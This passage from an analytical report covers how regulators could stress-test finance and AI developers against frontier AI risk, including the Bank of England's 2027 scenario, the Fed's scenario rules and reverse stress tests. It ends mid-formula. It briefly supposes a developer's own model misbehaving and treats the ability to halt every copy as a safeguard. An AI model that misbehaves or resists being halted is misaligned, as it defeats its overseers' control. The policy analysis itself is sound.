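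The Bank is also considering whether to expect stronger recovery arrangements for the most important services. One option is a "bare metal rebuild", in which a firm reconstructs its systems on empty machines in an isolated environment. Another is a stand-in facility that keeps a minimum service running. Both would help after an AI attack, an ordinary attack or a faulty software update. This partly answers the objection that AI safeguards are too specific to be worth preparing for a capability that may never arrive. For an exposed firm, the ability to recover is the closest equivalent to bank capital, although it does not help with stolen data.

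### The 2027 test

The Bank will include a frontier AI scenario in its 2027 Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026), which covers the plans in the Bank's November financial stability report. The test will assess how individual firms and the wider sector respond to incidents and restore services.

The Bank of England's *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)* describes an exercise that is exploratory, despite its name. The Bank invites all systemic firms, those whose failure could harm the whole financial system, to take part voluntarily and in rotation. In 2022 it asked users and providers of a retail payments scheme to model an incident that damaged the integrity of their data. The 2024 test covered wholesale services, which financial firms provide to one another. Participants supplied data and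 attended workshops on how they would respond. The 2026 test, on the failure of a cloud provider, began in April, and the Bank expects to publish its findings in summer 2027.

These tests have had some effect even without a pass mark. One finding in 2022 was that firms should plan both to deliver a failed payment another way and to reduce the harm from the failure, for example by giving the customer credit. The Financial Policy Committee also used the results of this voluntary exercise to revise its impact tolerance for payments, the amount of disruption it is prepared to accept.

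The 2024 findings may be more relevant to AI. The Bank concluded that firms needed to better understand what happens when they disconnect from one another. A bank that cuts its link to a hacked payment system protects itself but may also stop its customers' payments. If AI helps criminals attack several institutions in one week, many banks could face that choice at once, and their disconnections, though sensible precautions, might do as much damage as the attacks.

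As of early December 2026, the Bank has not published the contents of the 2027 scenario, including what the AI system can do, who controls it and which services fail. It also has not published a list of participants or of the data they must return. If the Bank keeps to the 2026 timetable, the test will start around April.

The most important unknown is whether the scenario will go beyond what existing models can do. A scenario built on what AI could do in late 2026 would test firms against a new threat, but not against a projected capability. It could also become outdated quickly. If the findings arrive in summer 2028, fifteen months after the start, and the length of tasks that AI can handle keeps doubling every four months, the best models will handle tasks about 13 times as long as at the start.

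Firms have reason to take part. Business Quarter reports that in a survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, 88 percent of respondents expected frontier AI's hacking abilities to have a moderate or high impact on their risks within two years. The authorities have also scheduled an exercise for themselves in December 2026 to see how they would coordinate if several frontier AI incidents happened at once. Rehearsing this early is sensible, since a supervisor used to dealing with one hacked bank at a time may have no plan for simultaneous attacks.

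### Market shocks

The Treasury Committee's recommendation was about market shocks, but the 2027 test is about disrupted services. The Bank is much further from testing how AI might affect markets.

Its main worry there is herding. Suppose hundreds of investment funds hand their trading to AI agents built on two or three similar models. When bad news arrives, the agents interpret it in much the same way and all sell. Prices fall, which the agents take as more bad news. Every agent may be doing what its owner wanted, so a regulator could inspect each one and find no fault. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports a similar concern that a bank under pressure could have less time to react if agents move deposits automatically.

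There is almost no experience with broadly autonomous AI agents to learn from. In the October survey that Business Quarter cites, 46 percent of the firms that answered in full had AI agents that could act within set restrictions, but only 2 percent had agents with broad autonomy. The Bank is therefore trying to generate evidence through Project Logos, in which language models manage portfolios in a simulated market. It is running the project with the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements, an institution owned by central banks.

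This is a promising way to build a transmission model without historical losses. If simulated agents sell together only under certain conditions, a regulator can ask firms how close they are to those conditions. The weakness is that the simulation has to use existing models. The trading agents of 2029 may be more or less alike than today's, and they will trade against people and other machines whose behavior nobody has recorded yet.

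Breeden said the work could explore whether to build public policy aims into the agents' objectives. An agent might, for instance, accept a slightly worse price rather than join a rush to sell. That would shift some of the burden from the firms that use the agents to whoever designs them, which no bank stress test does.

The Bank of England may still run a market test. *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (Claims Journal, October 2026), a Bloomberg story, reported that AI was one option for the Bank's next system-wide exploratory scenario, but that the Bank had not yet decided. Such an exercise traces a shock through banks, insurers and investment funds together. The current exercise, on private markets, already includes an AI shock of the opposite kind, in which AI companies lose value and the technology's development is held back.

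AI could hurt a bank by working too well or by disappointing investors in AI. Preparing for one does little to protect against the other. A bank could pass a test of falling AI share prices and still be defenceless against automated hackers. "An AI stress test" could mean either, and the Treasury Committee did not specify which it wanted.

### Imaginary bombs and insurers' books

In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter (2026) points out that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks.

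The exercise grew out of the attacks of September 11, 2001, after which many insurers stopped covering terrorism. In 2002 Congress agreed that the government would share the losses from large attacks. The Treasury's Federal Insurance Office now collects information from insurers in an annual data call, including estimated losses from hypothetical attacks that the Treasury describes.

An insurer can work out its losses from an imaginary bombing fairly mechanically. It finds the buildings, businesses and workers it covers near the site, estimates the damage and calculates what its policies would pay. The attack has never happened, but engineers know a good deal about what explosives do to buildings, and the insurer knows what it has insured.

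The answers matter to the Treasury because it may have to cover part of the losses. Under the terms Congress renewed in 2019, an insurer first pays losses equal to 20 percent of its previous year's premiums on the covered types of insurance. The government then pays 80 percent of the rest if the attack is large enough to qualify. If an insurer with $1 billion in covered premiums lost $700 million, it would pay the first $200 million plus a fifth of the remaining $500 million, for a total of $300 million, and the government would pay $400 million. The answers to an AI version would not bear on public spending in this way unless Congress also agreed to share AI losses.

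To price the risk, the insurer also needs to estimate how likely the loss is. If it thinks the attack has a 1 percent chance of happening in a year, its $300 million share adds $3 million to the expected yearly cost. At 0.1 percent, it adds $300,000. The Treasury can prescribe the attack, but that does not establish its probability. Serious forecasters disagree widely about AI, so a data call could produce useful loss figures and still leave premiums as uncertain as before.

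Carpenter's proposal would probably work best for an event such as an AI-driven attack that shuts down a large cloud provider. Insurers could count the customers who depend on that provider and read their policies to see who is covered. Reading the policies might be more useful than the resulting total, because some were presumably written before anyone thought about AI and may not make clear whether they cover such an attack. The exercise could reveal this ambiguity before a dispute reaches court.

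The government would learn much less from this method about the very worst outcomes. Policies have limits, and an insurer cannot pay out more than it has. If an AI system helped someone start a pandemic, insured losses could be a small fraction of the harm, and a modest total from the insurers would be badly misleading. A data call also shows who would pay for a disaster but does not require anyone to prevent it. Insurers might respond by raising premiums for customers with weak defences, or they might exclude AI from their cover, which would protect only the insurers.

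### Thirty years of climate

Climate change is a closer match for AI in one respect, because regulators had to imagine a world unlike any on record. The Bank of England began its climate exercise in June 2021. It had started an exploratory exercise on banks' access to cash in 2019, but Covid interrupted it. *Stress testing major UK banks and building societies* notes that some of the key findings from that earlier exercise came out only in March 2021.

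The Bank of England wrote three scenarios, each thirty years long, for the largest UK banks and insurers. In one, governments tighten climate policy early and steadily. In another, they delay until 2031 and then act so abruptly that they cause a recession. In the last, they add no new policies and the planet warms by 3.3°C.

That much warming would not normally arrive within thirty years. The Bank dealt with this by bringing forward damage that might otherwise occur between 2050 and 2080, and asked firms to apply the scenarios to their balance sheets as they stood at the end of 2020. An AI scenario could borrow the technique by testing banks as they are in 2027 against the attackers of 2029. The technique makes a distant hazard concrete, but it exaggerates the losses if firms would have adapted in the meantime, and the exaggeration could be large for AI because banks in 2029 will have better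 AI too.

Firms had to estimate their own losses and explain how they would change their business in response. In May 2022, the Bank reported that climate risks would reduce annual profits by about 10 to 15 percent on average, that early action would cost least, and that firms could probably absorb the losses. Many firms also found they knew too little about the companies they lent to, including how much carbon those companies emitted. The Bank had said in advance that it would not use the exercise to set capital requirements.

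The profit figure may be misleading because it spreads the damage over thirty years, which makes each year look manageable, whereas a real loss of confidence could happen within a month. An AI exercise could mislead in the same way if it reported average disruption over a year, when a bank's customers care about the worst three days.

The Bank had built its scenarios on shared ones from the Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS), a group of central banks and supervisors that has published climate scenarios since 2020. Sharing saves work and makes results from different countries easier to compare, but any mistake in the shared scenarios carries over to everyone who builds on them.

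In November 2024 the NGFS adopted a new estimate of economic damage, which sharply raised its projected losses. The estimate came from a paper that Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz had published in *Nature* that April. In 2025 Tom Bearpark, Dylan Hogan and Solomon Hsiang found that faulty data from Uzbekistan accounted for much of the result. Without Uzbekistan, the projected loss of world output by 2100 under high emissions fell from 62 percent to 23 percent. Kotz, Levermann and Wenz argued that their main conclusions survived after they corrected the data and adjusted their method, but they retracted the paper in December 2025 because the changes were too large for a correction.

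Central banks around the world were thus using scenarios that incorporated Uzbekistan's economic statistics from the 1990s. Climate economists at least had decades of data from many countries, and other researchers could check the calculation. AI forecasters rely heavily on METR's time horizon and on a study of Anthropic whose most important evidence is secret. An error in a shared AI scenario built on those sources could spread just as widely, and fewer people would be able to find it.

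Climate exercises have since become less prominent at the Bank. When MPs asked in July 2026 whether it still had strong teams working on climate, Bailey replied that it had to allocate resources according to relative risks and that AI had "come up the league table very rapidly" (Treasury Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026). A colleague said the Bank was gradually building climate into its ordinary tests. That may well be the right decision, but regulators can move on from an exploratory scenario more easily than from a legal requirement, and AI exercises could also become less prominent in a few years.

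Regulators are willing to write scenarios for events without precedent, but none of these exercises required a firm to reach a particular result. The US data call is compulsory, but insurers comply by answering it, however large their estimated losses. All of the exercises also address firms exposed to a risk rather than firms that contribute to it. For example, the Bank of England asked banks how climate change would affect their loans, but did not ask oil companies what they would do about their emissions.

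Its AI work follows the same pattern. The UK can designate a technology company as a critical third party and oversee the services it provides to banks. Breeden noted that this could include an AI provider, but the reason would be that banks depend on its services, not that its models could help someone attack them. In the Bank of England's operational test, institutions that the Bank does not regulate can take part only as observers and advisers. An AI developer could therefore help the Bank with the 2027 scenario without having to demonstrate its own readiness.

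## How severe a scenario should be

Financial firms in the UK plan for disruption that is "severe but plausible", and the Bank of England thinks frontier AI has made worse events plausible. Plausibility is how likely or coherent a scenario is, given what people know. Severity and plausibility conflict, because almost any change that makes a scenario more severe also makes it less likely. A firm told to plan for something severe but plausible therefore has to guess how severe its scenario should be.

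A scenario's likelihood also doesn't always match how coherent it seems. A recession in which unemployment reaches 20 percent and house prices halve is very unlikely but coherent, because people without wages stop paying their mortgages. In the United States in 2020, unemployment tripled and fewer people fell behind on their credit cards, when the government sent people money and lenders let them postpone payments. That combination sounds incoherent, and anyone who had proposed it in 2019 would have struggled to get a committee to approve it.

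### Four ways to choose

The simplest way to set a scenario's severity is to copy the worst event on record. Nobody can call such a scenario impossible, but it will be too mild if the next disaster is worse than any before it. In 2006, a regulator who used the worst post-war fall in American house prices would have prepared banks for a much smaller fall than the one that followed.

A regulator can instead choose a probability, such as one in a hundred, and look for an event that rare. In principle this treats different risks alike, but there is too little data to do it well. The United States has had about a dozen recessions since 1945, which is not enough to show what a one-in-a-hundred recession looks like.

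A regulator can also measure severity as the distance from normal conditions. If unemployment usually moves by about one percentage point a year, a five-point rise is five times the usual move. The regulator can set that distance without claiming to know how often such a rise occurs, though people will be tempted to convert it into a probability.

In a reverse stress test, a firm starts from its own failure and works out which events would cause it. The combined capital ratio of the 32 banks in the 2026 US test started at 12.8 percent, and the legal minimum is 4.5 percent, according to the Federal Reserve (2026). The Fed's scenario lowered the ratio by 1.6 points, whereas a reverse test would involve finding events that could lower it by 8.3 points, to the legal minimum. The regulator does not have to choose a severity in advance, but someone still has to judge whether those events are worth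 worrying about, because a firm that wants an easy test can always claim that only an extremely unlikely event would ruin it.

### The Fed's recipe

The Federal Reserve bases its severe scenario mainly on past recessions, adds some judgement and does not assign the scenario a probability. *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) explains this method, which the Fed calls the recession approach. The scenario should resemble American recessions since the Second World War, in which unemployment typically rose while incomes, inflation and interest rates fell. The Fed sets the path of unemployment first and then chooses paths for the other variables that fit it.

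The Fed's guide for unemployment is a rise of 3 to 5 percentage points over six to eight quarters, or a rise to 10 percent, whichever is higher. Unemployment was 4.5 percent at the end of 2025, so a five-point rise would have reached only 9.5 percent. The Fed therefore used 10 percent, a rise of 5.5 points.

The rise is fastest at the beginning, which gives banks less time to adapt. The Fed's formula for the path can be written as

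u(t) = u₀ + (u₁ − u₀)(2t/T − t²/T²)

Here u₀ is the starting unemployment rate, u₁ is the peak rate, T is the number of quarters from the start to the peak, and t is the number of quarters since the start. If unemployment starts at 4.5% and peaks at 10% seven quarters later, it rises by 1.5 percentage points in the first quarter and by 0.1 in the seventh.

House prices need different treatment because they drift upwards over the decades, so the Fed uses the ratio of house prices to disposable income per person. In the severe scenario this ratio falls by 25 percent or to its low of early 2012, whichever is the bigger drop. The Fed chose 25 percent because it was the average fall in three national housing slumps since 1980. To get a house price, the Fed then multiplies the ratio by its projection of income per person.

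Suppose the ratio's 2012 low is set at 100. If the ratio is now 150, the Fed lowers it to 100, a fall of a third. If it is now 110, returning to 100 would be a fall of only 9 percent, so the Fed applies the 25 percent fall, which lowers it to 82.5.

In those slumps the ratio took 19 to 30 quarters to reach its low point, but the stress test counts only nine quarters of losses. So the Fed looked for the steepest stretches within each slump, and it now expects to place the low point between the eighth and tenth quarters. The Bank of England similarly brought forward climate damage from the second half of the century.

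Both guides include an adjustment to avoid making downturns worse. If the Fed always added 5.5 points to unemployment, a scenario written in a slump with unemployment at 9 percent would reach 14.5 percent. Banks might then need more capital and cut their lending, which would deepen the slump. Economists call such a rule procyclical, because it amplifies the ups and downs of the economy. Under the Fed's guide, the increase is 3 to 5 points in that slump and 6.5 points in a boom with unemployment at 3.5 percent.

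The Fed's proposed guide for share prices works the same way. Prices in the scenario fall by 50 percent plus half of their rise over the previous year, up to a maximum of 60 percent. If prices fell that year, the scenario's fall is smaller, but at least 40 percent. The guide produces the 58 percent fall in the 2026 scenario if shares have risen by about 16 percent over the previous year.

The Fed adopted its updated stress-test framework in September, largely as proposed, as 鲍 reported in *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革* for the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. Banks with large trading operations will now face two different market shocks each year, and the Fed will count whichever costs the bank more. Using two shocks is a sensible way to avoid relying on a single scenario.

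### Was the 2026 scenario plausible?

The Federal Reserve published these final figures in February 2026:

| | End of 2025 | Baseline | Severe scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | 4.5% | Peaks at 4.6%, ends at 4.2% | Peaks at 10% |
| Share prices | | Rise 4–5% a year | Fall 58% in three quarters |
| VIX, an index of expected share-price volatility | 26% | Between 22% and 25% | Peaks at 72% |
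| Extra yield on BBB-rated corporate bonds over Treasury bonds | 1 point | Rises to 1.5 points | Rises to 5.7 points |
| House prices | | Rise gradually | Fall 30% |
| Commercial property prices | | Rise 4–5% a year | Fall 39% |

Fed Governor Stephen Miran welcomed comments on the draft but warned that its assumptions appeared implausible, according to FindKnowDo's *Fed Proposes Greater Transparency in Stress Testing Framework*.

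The Federal Reserve's *Review of Comments and Summary of Changes* (2026) records one outside commenter's detailed argument that several of the scenario's figures were too severe and would not occur together. The scenario's fall in share prices is larger than the 48 percent fall in the crisis of 2007–2009 and the 46 percent falls in the recessions of 1973 and 2001. The commenter also pointed out that volatility in the scenario stays near its peak for longer than it ever has in reality.

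The Fed replied that a test should include some things that have never happened, and that no two recessions are the same. It conceded that the combination might not match any post-war recession. It also accepted that a quicker decline in volatility might fit the historical data well, but kept the slow decline because the economy in the scenario is still getting worse at that point. This is a reasonable defence of the scenario's coherence, but it doesn't show that the scenario is likely, and the Fed has never claimed that it is.

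The Fed also heard the opposite complaint, from a commenter who feared that public consultation would make the scenarios repetitive and tie them to history, so that they missed unseen risks (Aiken, Williams and colleagues, 2026, *Final notice adopting the final 2026 stress test scenarios*). Barr made a similar objection. The Fed's staff had set several variables in the upper third of their permitted ranges, partly to keep overall severity predictable from year to year, and they acknowledged that this gives less weight to current risks. That choice is defensible when the test sets capital requirements and banks have to plan ahead, but it would be odd for AI, where a current risk is the reason for having the test.

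Miran and the commenter did get a small concession on coherence when the staff reduced the commodity price shocks in the extra market shock to make them more plausible in combination. The two parts of the test are still in tension, because a bank with a large trading business has to absorb both a draft market shock in which traders expect inflation to stay high and a main scenario in which inflation and interest rates fall.

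### Measuring whether things go together

Statisticians have a measure for combinations, the Mahalanobis distance. It gives the distance of a set of values from their average, and treats values that usually occur together as closer than values that do not. For two variables it is

d² = (x² − 2ρxy + y²) / (1 − ρ²)

Here x and y are standardised moves, each measured in units of its own standard deviation, or typical variation. The correlation ρ runs from −1, when the variables always move in opposite directions, to 1, when they always move together.

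Suppose that changes in unemployment and share prices have a correlation of −0.5, because shares tend to fall when unemployment rises. If unemployment rises by 2 standard deviations and shares fall by 2, then d² is 4/0.75, or 5.33, and the distance is 2.3. If both rise by 2, d² is 12/0.75, or 16, and the distance is 4.0. Each variable moves equally far in both cases, but a sharp rise in both together is much more unusual. If the variables follow bell curves, the chance of a distance of at least 2.3 is about 7 percent, while the chance of at least 4.0 is about 0.03 percent.

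*How to Find Plausible, Severe, and Useful Stress Scenarios* (2009), by Thomas Breuer, Martin Jandačka and colleagues, describes a method of writing scenarios based on this measure. The regulator first decides the greatest distance that still counts as plausible. A computer then searches every combination within that distance for the one that does the most damage to a particular bank, so the regulator doesn't set the severity directly.

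The worst combination depends on the bank. With a limit of 2.3, a bank that loses as much from a standardised rise in unemployment as from an equal standardised fall in shares does worst at the example's +2 and −2. A bank that only makes loans, and loses nothing directly when shares fall, does worst when unemployment rises by 2.3 and shares fall by 1.2. The Fed gives every bank the same main scenario, which makes results easy to compare but may miss the combination that would hurt a particular bank most.

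The method's weakness is that it relies on estimated correlations, usually drawn from mostly calm periods. Correlations often change in a crisis, as they did for credit card borrowers in 2020. Very large moves are also more common in financial markets than bell curves imply, so the 0.03 percent may be far too low.

### What carries over to AI

It is useful to ask whether a scenario's extreme assumptions are plausible in combination, even though no one can calculate a Mahalanobis distance for an AI catastrophe. That calculation requires correlations, and there is no record of losses from which to estimate them. An AI scenario contains at least three separate kinds of severity, each supported by very different evidence.

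| Kind of severity | Milder assumption | Harsher assumption | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of progress | Task length doubles every four months | It doubles every two months | Measurements of models since 2019 |
| Harm from a given capability | A break-in stops a bank's payments for a day | It also corrupts the bank's records | Ordinary hacking, but little from AI |
| Weakness of defences | Suppliers repair shared software in two days | They need three weeks | Past outages and drills |

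A regulator should state each assumption separately so that people can challenge one without rejecting the whole scenario. For example, a bank might accept a very fast trajectory but have good evidence that its suppliers can repair software sooner than the regulator assumes.

Some of the four methods of setting severity work better for AI than others. Copying the worst event on record does not work for harm, and it does not work well for speed either. AI has recently progressed faster than at any earlier time in METR's measurements, so a scenario based on the fastest progress on record would be close to the baseline.

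Reverse stress testing transfers best to AI capabilities that do not yet exist because it does not need a loss history. Suppose a developer's models would become dangerous once they could handle tasks ten times as long as they can today, and its safeguard would take eighteen months to prepare. A tenfold increase takes about 3.3 doublings, so the safeguard will be late if task length doubles in less than about 5.4 months.

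At the current doubling time of about four months, this developer fails in the baseline scenario, so there is no need to debate how extreme the stress scenario should be.

The danger level is still a guess, but the reverse test at least shows that the result depends on it. If the models become dangerous at 100 times today's task length instead of ten times, the critical doubling time falls to 2.7 months, and the developer passes the baseline trajectory but fails the severe one.

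### Three bad assumptions at once

Suppose a regulator wants a scenario that is bad but not absurd. For each of speed, harm and defences, it picks a value with a one-in-ten chance that reality will be as bad or worse. If the three are independent, the chance of all three being that bad is one in a thousand. Each assumption would look moderate on its own, but the scenario as a whole would be extremely rare. To keep the combined chance at one in ten, the regulator could make each assumption only slightly worse than the median, with a 46 percent chance that reality will be as bad or worse.

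Fast progress, severe harm and weak defences are probably not independent. If AI improves very fast, defenders have less time to repair their systems, though they also get better tools. Suppose fast progress has a 10 percent chance and raises the chance of severe harm to 30 percent, and fast progress and severe harm together raise the chance of weak defences to 50 percent. The chance of all three is then 1.5 percent, or about one in 67. That is fifteen times as likely as if the three were independent, but still much rarer than one in ten.

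Equally severe damage can also arise from different combinations of factors. Suppose damage is the number of attacks times the share that succeed times the days each victim needs to recover. If each factor's one-in-ten value is three times its median, setting all three to those values produces 27 times the median damage. Nine times the median number of attacks and three times the median recovery time would produce the same damage with a median success rate.

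If the factors are independent and their logarithms follow bell curves, damage at least 27 times the median has a chance of about one in 76. A regulator who wanted a one-in-ten level of damage would aim for about 6.7 times the median, and could reach it by setting each factor at roughly its one-in-four value. A regulator quoting a probability should know whether it refers to that exact kind of bad year (one in a thousand) or to any year with at least that much damage (one in 76).

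The Fed can put many variables in the upper third of their ranges with less risk of this problem, because those variables tend to get worse together in a recession. Nobody has seen how the three AI variables move together.

### Four months or two

A baseline might assume that the length of task AI can handle doubles every four months, and a stress scenario that it doubles every two. After a year, models in the stress scenario can handle tasks eight times as long as those in the baseline. Someone has to form an opinion about the future before either rate can be given a probability. Calling four months the median means thinking that faster and slower progress are equally likely, and calling two months a one-in-ten trajectory means giving progress at least that fast a 10 percent chance.

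METR's measurements don't give either probability, because their error range covers only the trend so far. A regulator who mistook that range for a forecast would calculate that a two-month doubling time is about seven standard deviations from the estimate and has a probability well below one in a billion, which no serious forecaster I know of believes.

Forecasters have given probabilities, but they disagree. The feedback loop that Erdil and Kokotajlo debated would fit ten years of progress, or thirty doublings at the current pace, into six months, which is a doubling about every six days. Reaching a two-month doubling time at some point in the same three years should be at least as likely as that. Two months is therefore a reasonable stress scenario on Erdil's odds of 10 to 20 percent, but too likely to count as one on Kokotajlo's, which are better than even.

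The date of the estimate also matters. If a regulator had taken its odds from the AI Futures Project in August, a speed-up that the project gave less than a one-in-twenty-five chance would have become the baseline by November, while most firms were still working through the scenario.

A regulator could fix the probability and ask a named panel for the trajectory. Each member would choose a doubling time such that, in their judgment, there is a one-in-ten chance that the actual average over the next two years will be shorter. If five members answered 3.5, 3, 2, 1.5 and 0.5 months, the regulator could use the median, 2 months, and publish the range. These answers are invented, but a real panel might well disagree as widely. Publishing the range would show firms that they were preparing for a scenario based on the panel's opinion, not on a measured frequency.

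The regulator could instead copy the Fed and use a rule that doesn't depend on a probability. For example, it might halve the latest doubling time, from four months to two. But if progress sped up to a two-month doubling time, the rule would give one month, and a year's growth in the scenario would rise from 64-fold to 4,096-fold. The Fed's adjustment for downturns would suggest using a smaller shock when conditions are already bad.

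That adjustment makes little sense for developers. The Fed eases off because stricter capital requirements could deepen a recession, whereas stricter safeguards would not speed up AI and might slow it down. The Fed's reasoning applies more to banks and other exposed firms, because a regulator that demanded rushed software repairs during a wave of attacks could cause outages.

### The case for one in ten

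Suppose the regulator has a panel and has to decide whether to ask for a one-in-ten or a one-in-a-hundred trajectory. The argument for one in ten has four premises:

1. Firms can't prepare for every speed of progress, so the regulator has to stop somewhere.
2. Forecasters can estimate a one-in-ten trajectory roughly, but not a one-in-a-hundred one.
3. The rest of the scenario will also be pessimistic, so the whole will be rarer than one in ten.
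4. Preparation for anything faster would cost more than it could be expected to save.

Firms can only respond so quickly. With a one-month doubling time, the developer in the earlier example would have 3.3 months to install a safeguard. If no developer could do it in less than six months, all of them would fail, and the regulator would not learn which was better prepared. Companies would also have good reason to attack the test as unrealistic. Miran, who was inside the Fed, complained about a scenario whose main figures were close to those of past recessions. An AI regulator would have much less history to cite in its defence.

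Forecasters' one-in-ten estimates are easier to check than their estimates of rarer events, but this helps less with AI than it seems to. If a forecaster gives a one-in-ten chance to each of fifty unrelated events, about five should happen, and a regulator can check. Fifty forecasts can hardly separate a one-in-a-hundred chance from a one-in-a-thousand chance, because the probability that none of the events happens is 60 percent in the first case and 95 percent in the second. AI follows only one trajectory, so the regulator cannot rerun the decade to check even a one-in-ten estimate. But forecasters have at least argued about probabilities near one in ten, and the regulator can see their reasons.

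The third premise depends on the regulator's other choices. If the regulator combines a one-in-ten trajectory with average harm and average defences, the whole scenario is no rarer than the trajectory. The period also matters, because two regulators could both say "one in ten" and mean very different amounts of preparation. A one-in-ten chance over three years is about 3.5 percent a year, while a one-in-ten chance every year comes to 27 percent over three years.

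How severe the scenario should be then depends on what a safeguard costs and how large a loss it would prevent. Suppose a safeguard costs $50 million and would prevent a loss of $1 billion if AI progressed fast enough to cause it. The safeguard is worth buying if the chance of such progress is above 5 percent, so a one-in-ten trajectory justifies the expense but a one-in-a-hundred trajectory does not. If the loss were $20 billion, the safeguard would be worth buying at any chance above 0.25 percent, and a one-in-a-hundred trajectory would justify it.

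The fourth premise therefore holds for a bank that faces a few bad days, but not for a developer whose model could help someone kill thousands of people. Firms do not bear all of such a loss, which is one reason to have a regulator.

Too severe a scenario wastes money, but too mild a scenario gives false comfort, because a firm passes and stops worrying. A scenario can also give false comfort if it is severe in the wrong direction. The Federal Reserve's 2026 scenario had bigger falls in share and commercial property prices than its 2025 scenario, yet banks' combined capital ratio fell less than in recent years. It attributes part of this to higher interest income.

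The Levy Economics Institute's *Smoothing the Stress Test* (2026) argues that the test captures the income banks earn from high interest rates but not all the losses those rates cause on their assets. The main scenario also assumes that short-term rates fall almost to zero, which rules out a recession in which rising costs drive inflation and rates stay high. The criticism is slightly overstated, because the additional market shock does include expectations of high inflation. But most of the 32 banks do not face that shock, and making shares fall 70 percent instead of 58 would not test how those banks would cope with high inflation and high rates.

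An AI regulator could make the same mistake by spending months arguing over whether the doubling time should be two months or one. Both scenarios describe smooth progress at a known developer, so neither would prepare a firm for a stolen model or for a system that suddenly acquires a skill nobody was measuring. The regulator would probably do better to set the trajectory at a one-in-ten severity and spend the remaining effort on a second scenario with a different cause.

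For harms too large to recover from, I would not rely on a one-in-ten trajectory, and nobody can estimate a one-in-a-hundred trajectory. The regulator could instead use a reverse stress test for these harms, asking the developer how fast its models would have to improve before its safeguards were late. If the answer were three months and the current figure is four, the developer would have to explain why it was comfortable with such a small margin.

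## Turning a scenario into a requirement

A duty to explain a small margin is weak, because a developer can send in an explanation and carry on as before. A bank that does badly in the Fed's scenario has to hold more capital. If its capital then falls below the required level, it faces automatic limits on dividends, share buybacks and bonuses.

### The bank formula

The stress capital buffer is the part of a large bank's requirement that depends on the test, and it comes on top of the legal minimum. The Federal Reserve calculates it as the fall from the bank's starting capital ratio to its lowest projected ratio in the severe scenario, plus four quarters of planned dividends. There is also a floor, which the Levy Economics Institute includes in its version of the formula:

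buffer = max(fall in capital ratio + dividends, 2.5%)

Suppose a bank's capital ratio starts at 13.0 percent and falls to 10.0 percent in the scenario, and its planned dividends equal 0.6 percent of its risk-weighted assets. The buffer is 3.0 plus 0.6, or 3.6 percent, which is above the 2.5 percent floor. With the 4.5 percent minimum, the bank needs a ratio of at least 8.1 percent. If the ratio had fallen only to 11.8 percent, the sum would have been 1.8 percent, and the floor would have raised the buffer to 2.5 percent.

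The Fed's projection leaves out dividends on common shares, so the formula adds those planned for the year in which the requirement will apply.

Citigroup's actual buffer is also 3.6 percent, according to the Federal Reserve's *Large Bank Capital Requirements* (2026). Citigroup also has a surcharge of 3.5 percent because its failure could harm the global financial system, which brings its total requirement to 11.6 percent. JPMorgan Chase is at the 2.5 percent floor, as are 13 of the other 32 banks on the list. Two of those 13 are there only because they have not yet had a buffer informed by a test. For many of the banks at the floor, a slightly harsher scenario would not change the requirement. In the 2026 test the banks' combined ratio fell by 1.6 points, and a bank with that result would need dividends above 0.9 percent before the scenario affected its requirement.

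A bank that disagrees with its buffer has 15 days to ask the Fed to reconsider. If it needs more capital, it can sell shares or keep more of its profits, whether or not it agrees with the Fed about what the next recession will look like.

From 2028, the Fed will average each bank's two most recent stress test results. If a bank's ratio fell by 2 points in one test and 3 in the next, the Fed would use 2.5. 鲍 reports that the Fed expects this to halve the yearly swings in requirements. The Levy Economics Institute objects that when risk is rising, the requirement will rise too late. That objection would be much stronger for AI, because if task length doubles every four months, last year's result describes models that could handle tasks only one-eighth as long as today's models can.

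### What could take the place of capital

Capital requirements suit banks because bank losses are sums of money. Money can also cover some losses caused by AI. A bank with enough of it can refund stolen deposits, rebuild its systems and compensate customers for a lost week of business. But money can't bring back people who die in a pandemic, and it can't undo the theft of a model, because the thief can keep copies. Leaked medical records fall in between, since a hospital can compensate its patients but can't make the records secret again.

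An AI regulator would therefore need to require other things:

| Substitute for capital | What a regulator could measure | What it helps with | What it doesn't help with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards built in advance | The date on which each one works | The harm it was designed for | Most other harms |
| Security level | The strongest attacker the firm can keep out | Theft of a model | Misuse by paying customers |
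| Tested response and recovery | Hours until a service is back, in a drill | Most attacks and outages | Harm that nobody can undo |
| Outside evaluation capacity | Experts available, and the access they get | Finding problems the firm missed | Fixing them |
| Ability to halt a deployment | Minutes until every copy stops, in a drill | Misuse or misbehaviour of the firm's own model | Stolen or openly released models |
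| Insurance | The amount of cover, and the exclusions | Compensating victims | Deaths, and losses above the policy limit |

For a developer, the ability to halt a deployment is probably the closest equivalent to a bank's capital. It works whether the problem is a criminal customer, a flaw in training or something nobody thought of. But a company may be reluctant to switch off a model that hospitals and payment systems depend on. A drill that rehearses a halt is therefore convincing only if those customers have another way to operate.

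The other requirements can be checked only as quickly as outside evaluators can work. METR's study of Anthropic took eleven weeks. At the current pace, the length of the tasks that the best models can handle grows by about half in that time. If several developers needed a study like that in the same quarter, there might not be enough qualified evaluators. A regulator could require developers to book and pay for evaluators in advance, with the money going through the regulator to keep the evaluators independent.

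Insurance is the weakest of the six at preventing harm, although an insurer might insist on inspections before it sells a policy.

Unlike bank capital, these substitutes also aren't interchangeable. Excellent security can't make up for a developer's inability to halt its model. A regulator would therefore have to set a minimum for each, which would make the requirement longer and easier to attack as excessive.

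### Mehta's three buffers

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026), presented at a machine learning conference in July, is the fullest proposal for adapting bank capital rules to AI. It covers the models that developers use inside their own companies, where the most capable versions usually appear first and few rules apply.

Under the proposal, developers and outside testers would report dangerous capabilities and security breaches to a government clearinghouse, and expert groups with plans already in place would respond. Separate rules would impose "buffers", meaning more testing, independent audits and restrictions on what a model may do. Three measures would determine the size of the buffers.

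Effective compute-at-risk (ECAR) estimates how much damage a misbehaving model could do:

ECAR = C × A × R

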